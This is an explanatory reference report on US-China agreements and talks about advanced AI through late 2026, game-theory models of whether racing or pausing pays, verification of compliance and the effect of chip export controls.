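# US-China agreements on advanced AI: joint development, benefit sharing and verification

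## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have the two strongest artificial intelligence industries, and each competes mainly with the other. Their governments first held formal talks on AI in 2024. In 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping raised the subject at three successive summits, and the two governments now have a dialogue on it. This reference covers the AI agreements that exist between the two countries, those that people have proposed, what each would require in practice, and how either government could tell whether the other was complying.

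*Advanced AI* here means the most capable current general-purpose systems and their expected successors. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies build these systems with *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI, which they measure in chips or arithmetic operations. Training produces *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Washington tries to limit China's compute with *export controls*, rules that forbid selling chips, equipment or software abroad or require a licence to do so.

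The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its official name for AI in general, whereas most writers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. An American official who speaks of an "SI incident" may therefore mean something as ordinary as a program breaking into a website.

### How far ahead the United States is

American officials negotiate in the belief that the United States is well ahead of China in AI. In May 2026 Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", though he said their industry was very advanced. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* covers both interviews. The claims had not changed by November. Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times report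 *Bessent*, reports that Trump ranked China second, with no other country close. On 20 November Bessent said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" on chips, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

These are Washington's latest public estimates, but they are loose, and none puts a figure on the gap. Leads in models, chip-making and total compute are different quantities, and Bessent's "many years" refers only to chip-making. A country can be years behind in making chips but much closer in models if it can buy or rent hardware abroad. The remarks also don't include either country's share of the world's compute, which negotiators would need to know before they could design a limit on development that both sides found fair.

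Belief in an American lead has political effects whether or not it is accurate. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests that it gives Trump more leeway to approve talks. But Trump has also cited the race as his reason for caution, telling Fox News in May that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing.

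### The kinds of agreement

Agreements between rivals differ in how much each side must reveal or give up. The table lists six kinds, roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Kind of agreement | What each government undertakes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talking and warning | To meet regularly, and to warn or question the other side about a dangerous AI event through an *incident channel*, an agreed line and procedure | Both governments announced a dialogue and a channel in September 2026 |
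| Declaring restraint | To state that it will not use AI in certain ways | A White House statement on nuclear weapons (2024); a spoken understanding on military AI (2026) |
| Researching safety together | To share tests, methods or findings that make AI safer | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices |
| Limiting development | To refrain from building or releasing some systems | No agreement known |
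| Sharing benefits | To pass on part of the gain from advanced AI as money, access, compute or technology | No agreement known |
| Building together (*joint development*) | To build a system with shared staff, compute, funding or control | No agreement known |

Diplomats would class the first kind as a *confidence-building measure*, a step that reduces the risk of one side misreading the other without limiting capabilities. Such a measure can be useful with little *verification*, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. A limit on development would need more verification, because each government would be giving up something it wants and would worry that the other had secretly continued.

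Everything Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI so far involves talking, warning or declaring restraint. These agreements are all *political commitments*, public undertakings that do not legally bind either government. Much of their significance depends on their exact wording, who published them, and whether the other government published the same wording.

### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

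President Joe Biden met Xi in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, and they agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The discussions produced no joint statement, cooperation project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs. Each side issued its own summary. The Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive", while the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

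Part of the trouble was that the two delegations wanted different things. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included specialists in AI safety and critical technologies. The Americans wanted a channel for managing risk, and they complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with the science ministry and the technology regulators in support. Beijing seems to have treated the meeting as another way to steady the relationship, much as it had once treated climate talks, and it used the occasion to object to American controls on AI chips. Neither delegation could resolve the other's complaints at the meeting.

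The two governments also disagreed about who should make rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, with standards based on broad consensus. The United States did not endorse this and was wary of words such as "rules" and "standards". Nobody had presented the Geneva talks as more than a first meeting, and Geopolitechs considers it a meaningful step that the two sides sat down calmly at all.

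Biden and Xi met for the last time while both were in office at a summit in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries had confirmed, at leader level and in formal political language, that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

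The Lima commitment is clear but narrow. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not conventional weapons or the software that might alert a president to an attack under way. Both governments presumably wanted to do what it requires anyway, so it is easy to keep and a poor test of whether they could agree to something that required sacrifices.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and for more than a year his administration showed little interest in AI safety talks with China. On AI, the two governments bargained mainly over chips. Safety came up again in May 2026, when Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017.

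The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef, poultry, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, a new Board of Trade and a new Board of Investment.

Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, told reporters that the presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) adds that both countries worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

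The American account came only from interviews, which did not quite match. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices that would keep AI models away from non-state actors. When Fox News asked Trump whether there would be guardrails, he answered "That could be", explained why competition made them awkward, and finished by saying that he did want some. Guo described a much broader undertaking, in which two major AI powers would promote the development and governance of the technology for the common good. The three descriptions could be compatible, or they could suggest that the presidents had agreed to hold talks but had not yet settled the subject.

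This matched the rest of the summit. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity" in which Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, and the two meant different things by stability.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

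By July officials were planning AI talks for September, ahead of Xi's visit to the United States. The talks would be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American one with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) includes only one sentence about the AI talks. Bessent described the meeting more warmly, as CNA reported in *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

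China's commerce ministry then called the New York session the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run earlier AI talks in Geneva in 2024, more than two years before, but tariff negotiators ran the New York session. The trade mechanism gives the dialogue senior officials and a regular schedule. However, either side might be tempted to bargain away AI safety for concessions on goods such as soybeans, or to let a tariff dispute delay talks about AI accidents.

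Xi's three-day visit to Washington produced the fullest written outcome on AI to date. The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports from the fact sheet that the two sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence". They would also hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

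The Chinese foreign ministry's version, quoted by The Straits Times, lists the same dialogue, channel and month as the American version, but uses "AI" wherever the Americans wrote "SI". The governments agree on the substance, but the White House said the leaders had also agreed on the new term, while the ministry kept using the old one.

The difference is harmless for now, since everyone involved knows which technology is meant, but it could become a real problem in a more ambitious text. A limit on "super intelligence" would cover nearly all AI under official American usage, but perhaps no existing system under the word's ordinary meaning. Drafters would have to define the systems they meant by some other test, such as capability or compute.

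The larger gap in the September texts is that they do not specify what the channel is for. Berkowitz notes that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both sides also promised faster work on military crisis communications, and judged that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs. After the visit, Beijing disclosed that the two militaries also planned a memorandum on preventing accidents. News of the AI dialogue in May had also come from the Chinese side.

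### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent set out American expectations in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times published Reuters' account as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said a third Trump–Xi meeting, due the following week in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices on how to evaluate and test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He repeated that they would set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries, telling the audience to "harbor no illusions".

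Of these items, only the channel was backed by matching statements from both governments. The exchange on testing was new and potentially the most substantial item, since it would move the two countries from talking about AI risk towards working on it. But these were one side's prepared remarks, and they used the word "expect", which falls short of a commitment.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding that humans should "always be involved" when SI makes military decisions, and that SI should never take major military action on its own. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

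This agreement is the broadest restraint on AI that an American official has attributed to both presidents, and the most weakly documented. VOA reported that it appears in no written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's account beside Xinhua's, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's reported words are consistent with a promise about military decisions but don't amount to one, since a government could sincerely favour human control of AI and still let a drone choose its targets within an area marked out by a human officer.

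Bessent described the arrangement's scope in two different ways in the same interview. He said that humans would take part in *any* military decision that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover even air defence systems that fire faster than a person can react, while the second would allow a general to approve a campaign and leave the rest to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide what counts as a major action or as enough human participation.

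The 2026 understanding covers far more than the narrow commitment made in Lima in 2024. The White House put the Lima commitment in writing, but the only public source for the military content of the 2026 understanding is one American official.

At a press conference on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports. He did not say what the guardrails were, and he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In his speech at the APEC summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He may see these positions as compatible because a deal between two governments need not be globalist.

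The only text that both presidents issued together in Shenzhen also does not mention AI. It is a declaration they made with President Vladimir Putin of Russia, whom they met the same day, and it is reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). Its four points cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. The last repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. The three leaders did not include Lima's sentence about human control, though it would have fitted there easily. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

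### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

The September outcomes promised another round of the AI dialogue in November, but it is uncertain whether it took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gave the date as 27 November and said that the two sides were preparing the session within the trade consultation mechanism and had held several exchanges about the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, also described the round as due that month. Abiri proposed that it cover what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent had said he expected. No account of a session on 27 November has come to light from either government or the press, so it may have been held quietly or postponed.

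Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The known unfinished business is the military accident-prevention memorandum, which is still in draft. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. Lower-level contacts have continued. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea.

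In Shenzhen the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan on what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Either the plan or the memorandum would be a natural place to record the understanding on military AI, if both governments accept Bessent's account of it.

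## Why rivals race, and when a deal beats racing

The usual objection to an AI agreement that goes beyond talks and declarations is that neither government can risk stopping while the other continues. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes this argument as "if we don't build it, then they will" and disputes it. Whether the objection holds depends largely on how dangerous each government believes a race to be. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show how dangerous they would have to believe it is for the objection to fail.

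### Two games that look alike

The objection treats the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. If China pauses, the United States can win easily by carrying on, and if China races, the United States has to race to avoid losing. China reasons the same way, so both race. Promising to stop doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

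In a *stag hunt*, by contrast, each side wants to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the other will help goes after the hare. In the AI version, each government would rather pause than win a dangerous race, provided the other pauses too. A race can still start if one government fears that the other won't pause, but reassurance can prevent it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and argue that the race to superintelligence is one.

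The difference is whether a government would still want to race if it knew its rival had stopped. The more dangerous it thinks racing is, the less it will want to race.

The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how danger can change a game in this way. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both develop AI unsafely and 1 each if both develop it safely. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6. Within a single round there is no dilemma, because the players do best together when both are unsafe. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can each expect 59, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. These amounts are equal when the risk of disaster is about 13%. Both players do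 better by racing if the risk is lower than that, and by both staying safe if it is higher, although being unsafe still earns more in any single round.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have built similar models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) compares strategies for reaching AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

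Danger may also leave both outcomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily in the background. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both run a risk of a disaster that ends their profits. For two firms that are level with each other and with safety research, keeping pace with that research is worth at least as much as racing when

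λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the effective rate of disaster in a race and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The right-hand side is the extra growth in profits that the firms get from racing, so restraint is worthwhile when racing adds at least as much danger as growth.

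Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the danger is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, so firms with identical interests could end up in either, depending on what they expect of each other. Faster safety research favours restraint, but a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself. The model describes firms that care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that it might also apply to the United States and China.

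### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm C, measured relative to the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

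A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a risk it avoids if it pauses and still wins. Pausing lowers its chance of winning, though not to zero. How much depends on technological uncertainty, σ. The higher σ is, the harder it is to predict the result from the two states' capabilities.

At equal capability, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive give the following thresholds.

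| Cost of losing control (C) | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race | Stag hunt |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause | Pause | Both pause without needing a deal |

Diplomacy can help most in the middle row, where a pause suits both states but each needs confidence in the other. The thresholds are quite sensitive to the assumptions. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, because losing is less frightening. If σ instead doubles to 0.2, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speeding up does less to ensure a win.

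A government might therefore make a pause more attractive by making it less dangerous to lose the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. The paper doesn't present this as a route to a pause, but it would lower W if it worked.

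When capabilities are unequal, the weaker state is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 70% of the time if both states made the same choice. With the original W and σ, the leader will match a pause once C exceeds about 0.55, but the follower will do so only once C exceeds about 2.6. The follower would probably lose if both paused, so it gains more by racing. If the gap in capability is wide enough, the model has a stable outcome in which the leader pauses and the follower races.

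Roussel and colleagues show that a pause can be in a state's interest. It is much less clear whether one is in either country's interest now. Their 15% figure is a judgement drawn from surveys of AI researchers, which they admit carry significant uncertainty. Their model also assumes that each state chooses only once and that a state that chooses to pause does so, which leaves out the cheating that would worry negotiators most.

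The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI is also dated. It consists largely of open letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office with less interest in AI safety talks. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

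### Several dangers at once

These models mostly reduce the danger of a race to one number. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) separate it into three risks. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, because it would encourage governments to automate military decisions and leave them unsure who was stronger. Or the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman list war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy at home.

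Both papers argue that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival that cares about survival would have strong reason to stop the United States from building it, and a technology powerful enough to overwhelm China would be very dangerous if the United States lost control of it. This argument depends on the same assumption, so someone who expects AI to spread slowly, with no decisive advantage for anyone, has less reason to race and also less reason to fear a war over the result.

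Leopold Aschenbrenner made a careful case for racing in 2024. He argued that the United States could use some of a large lead to work on safety, then negotiate an international regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China doesn't respond as the United States gets further ahead and Washington uses its lead for safety when the time comes. They doubt that either condition would hold.

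They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since they see neither the secrecy nor the public statements they would expect. If they are right, an American sprint might prompt China to start racing. But public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and American planners are unlikely to rely on it alone.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two rivals compete to develop transformative AI. The winner gets 100, the loser gets 10, and a disaster leaves both with 0. The leader wins 70% of races that avoid disaster. A race has a 20% chance of disaster, and a deal reduces this to 5%.

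If they race, the leader can expect 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10) = 58.4. The follower can expect 0.8 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10) = 29.6. Together they expect 88.

Under a deal, they share the whole 110 and have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, so together they expect 104.5. The extra 16.5 comes entirely from the lower risk. The follower will refuse anything below 29.6, about 28% of the expected total. The leader will refuse anything below 58.4, which leaves at most 46.1, or about 44%, for the follower. The deals between these limits make up the *bargaining range*, and each leaves both sides better off than no deal.

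If the deal didn't reduce the risk, the total would be 88 again and there would be no surplus to divide. A small reduction would leave only a narrow range of splits that both sides would accept. If the deal cut the risk only to 15%, the total would be 93.5 and the follower's share would have to be between about 32% and 37.5%. The leader would then reject a 60/40 split that it would have accepted with a larger reduction.

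Overconfidence can also leave no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose the deal does cut the risk to 5%, but the leader thinks it has a 90% chance of winning a race and the follower puts its own chance at 40%. The leader now demands at least 72.8 and the follower at least 36.8. Together that is 109.6, more than the 104.5 available, so they can't agree. This is one reason American claims of a long lead matter. If Beijing doesn't share Washington's estimate of the lead, the two will disagree about what a fair deal is, even if they agree that a race is dangerous.

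### Why a good deal may not last

Both sides may sign a deal that one of them later wants to break because power has shifted between them. This is called the *commitment problem*.

With a 60/40 split in the original example, the leader expects 62.7 from the deal, more than the 58.4 it would get by racing. But if it could continue development in secret, its chance of winning would rise to 80% and the 20% risk of disaster would return. If nobody noticed, it could expect 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10) = 65.6, so it would do better by cheating than by keeping to the deal.

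Detection changes the calculation. If the follower discovers the cheating and both return to the original race, the leader falls back to 58.4. With a chance of detection *p*, it keeps the deal when

58.4*p* + 65.6(1 − *p*) < 62.7

This requires *p* to exceed about 40%. A monitoring system that missed more than half of all violations could still be good enough.

The result is fragile, though. Changing only the leader's chance of winning after undetected cheating gives these thresholds:

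| Leader's chance of winning if it cheats undetected | Value of cheating undetected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.0 | None |
| 80% | 65.6 | About 40% |
| 85% | 69.2 | About 60% |
| 90% | 72.8 | About 70% |

A difference of fifteen percentage points in this number separates a deal that needs no monitoring from one that needs to catch most violations, and nobody can measure the number in advance. Slow detection also raises the original 40% threshold. If the follower catches the cheating so late that the leader keeps half its gain and wins 75% of races, the threshold rises to about 81%. Fudenberg and Koh find something similar with firms. The longer a firm can hide new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it becomes to sustain restraint.

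Giving the leader a larger share can partly replace detection. At a 63/37 split, the leader expects 65.8 from the deal, slightly more than from undetected cheating at 80%. The follower gives up some of its gain, but the leader has less reason to cheat.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse the same problem for an agreement that governments would enforce through special processors attached to AI chips. They give each side 1 for keeping the agreement and 0 for either losing the race or suffering a disaster. In their model an agreement is stable when

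U × (1 − D) × P < 1

where U is the value of winning, D is the chance that a race ends in disaster, and P is the chance that whoever defects first goes on to win. They suggest U = 1.5 and D = 10% as reasonable values, and the agreement is then stable as long as P is below 0.74. Quick detection keeps P close to 0.5, because the other side can respond before the cheater has built a lead.

With these values the agreement looks sturdy, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that much depends on U. Raising it to 2 lowers the limit on P to about 0.56, which a modest head start might exceed. At the other extreme, sufficient danger makes cheating pointless however likely it is to succeed. The inequality puts this point at D > 1 − 1/U, or about 33% when U is 1.5. (The paper prints the condition as D > 1/U, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

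They also apply the model to joining an agreement when one side may start well ahead. They believe a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join. But at their suggested values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 times as much to it as the agreement. It would join if the risk of disaster were above about 17%, or if the follower offered concessions that made the agreement worth more to it than racing.

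The model also treats defeat by a rival as just as bad as a catastrophe that destroys both countries. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would prefer defeat, and that allowing for this would make defection more tempting in some cases.

How an agreement is enforced affects how it might fail. If the chips only report violations, each government keeps plenty of unrestricted computing power, and the agreement could collapse into a sudden race. If the chips block forbidden work, a government can't simply withdraw and start racing. But a government that secretly bypassed the block could race while its rival's chips were still restricted, which would raise P.

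### Preventive attack and believable restraint

The follower also has a commitment problem. Suppose it accepts the 60/40 split and an expected 41.8, but the leader later becomes so powerful that nobody can make it honor the deal. The follower would then get something like the loser's 10. If it sees this coming, almost any action that offers more than 10 looks attractive, including a very risky one. This is the logic of *preventive war*, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later.

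There are good reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. Neither government seems likely to start a nuclear war over data centres that appear to be doing harmless work. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

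Fear of the advantage can be dangerous even if the advantage isn't real. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find nuclear submarines or make missile defence reliable, and so take away a country's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts, but a government that wasn't sure they would might still act quickly in a crisis.

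Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They model this as a game in which the leader knows whether it is aggressive but the follower does not. The leader signals restraint, and the follower decides whether to attack. If the follower does not attack, the leader acquires overwhelming power and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader would gain V from using it but incur a penalty *m* for breaking its word, so the promise restrains that leader only if *m* is at least V.

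V could be enormous and *m* could shrink. A state that dominated the world might not care much about its reputation abroad, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. The government's intentions could also change, because elections replace leaders and gaining great power can change what leaders want. One president's sincere promise is weak evidence of what a later one would do with capabilities that nobody has yet had.

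To help with this problem, a measure has to change what the leader would gain, or what it could do, after it had become powerful. Private assurances don't help, since an aggressive government would offer them too. Spending money now to prove good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack, so it would spend the same amount and wait.

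One such measure is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, while the host country could seize or destroy them. Even after AI had made the United States vastly richer and stronger, the deposit would have to be large enough that losing it mattered and secure enough that the United States couldn't take it back.

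More ambitiously, the United States could build AI systems that lack the relevant abilities or refuse to use them against other countries. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and China would also need to know that the United States had no secret system without the restriction. Patell and Guest also describe weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, but these would have to make up much of the arsenal and be hard to fool.

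More ordinary steps are available sooner, including tighter congressional control over the use of force and published rules for how the government uses AI. Patell and Guest think each would probably be inadequate alone, but several together might help. They are more hopeful than the game suggests, because a real adversary would be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would use it. Restraint then only has to make an attack seem too risky, and perhaps only until the adversary catches up.

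A follower might still want more than a promise of survival. Aarne and Petrie distinguish *sovereignty guarantees*, under which the leader may pull ahead but promises not to threaten others, from *balance-of-power guarantees*, which stop it from pulling too far ahead. Leaders would prefer to give the first kind, but followers have reason to demand the second, and to do so early, while they still have the military and economic weight to bargain. This is a reason for China to negotiate over the balance of power now rather than accept American assurances and leave it until later.

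### Do states only care about being ahead?

All the deals above assume that a government will accept one that makes it better off. Many students of international politics doubt this. They argue that states worry about relative gains, because a rival that gains more today may be a threat tomorrow. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, expresses the same view. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts it in a formula, in which a country's security is

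its own capability − ψ × its rival's capability

and ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. A country that pauses alone to work on safety loses security under this formula whenever its rival keeps going. The paper concludes that both countries will cut safety to the minimum, which is the prisoner's dilemma again.

Agreement is harder when each side cares about relative gains. In the worked example, if each side subtracts half of what the other gets (ψ = 0.5), the follower's acceptable share narrows from between 28% and 44% to between about 34% and 39%. As ψ rises, the most lopsided splits become unacceptable first, but at any value below 1 there are still deals that both sides prefer to racing. At ψ = 1, the only remaining split gives the follower about 36%, and both sides are indifferent between that split and racing.

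The formula also works badly for disasters. If both countries end up with nothing, the difference between them is zero, which counts as a tie. A follower that loses the race gets 10 − 100ψ, which is negative once ψ passes 0.1, so even a mildly competitive government would rather see both countries ruined than come second. Few governments would endorse that preference, and if survival itself is given some value, the stag hunt becomes possible again.

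Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. A negotiator would therefore need to know how Beijing and Washington rank defeat against disaster, as well as how likely each thinks disaster is.

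## Export controls, espionage and domestic politics

Washington restricts most of the obvious things the United States could offer China in a deal to share the gains from AI, including chips, chipmaking machines, rented computing power, access to models, model weights and help from researchers. China also limits exports of rare earths and other materials that American manufacturers need, and in 2026 it held its own companies back from importing American chips.

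### Chips

The United States began controlling exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began judging each application separately.

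Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the strict terms. Nvidia could ship to China and Macau at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for domestic use. A third party in the United States had to test the chips, and Washington charged a 25% tariff on them as they passed through the country from the factory in Taiwan.

Few of the chips reached mainland China. By May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). None had arrived, and one person familiar with the matter said that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Washington had licensed more buyers by July, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China,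 but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). In August, Beijing let in the first few chips case by case, but most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, but gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but that figure is a poor measure of how much compute China gained. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. The Vanguard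 USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

Trump said in May that China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own" chips. A Chinese analysis, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), puts more of the blame on the American terms. Testing the chips in the United States raised fears of tampering or backdoors, and paying Washington a share of each sale looked like accepting its authority over China's supply chain. These explanations are compatible, because Chinese chips already made up more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, which let Beijing turn down terms it disliked. A negotiator who offers H200s in return for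 restraint on AI is therefore offering chips that Beijing has largely declined to buy even without that condition.

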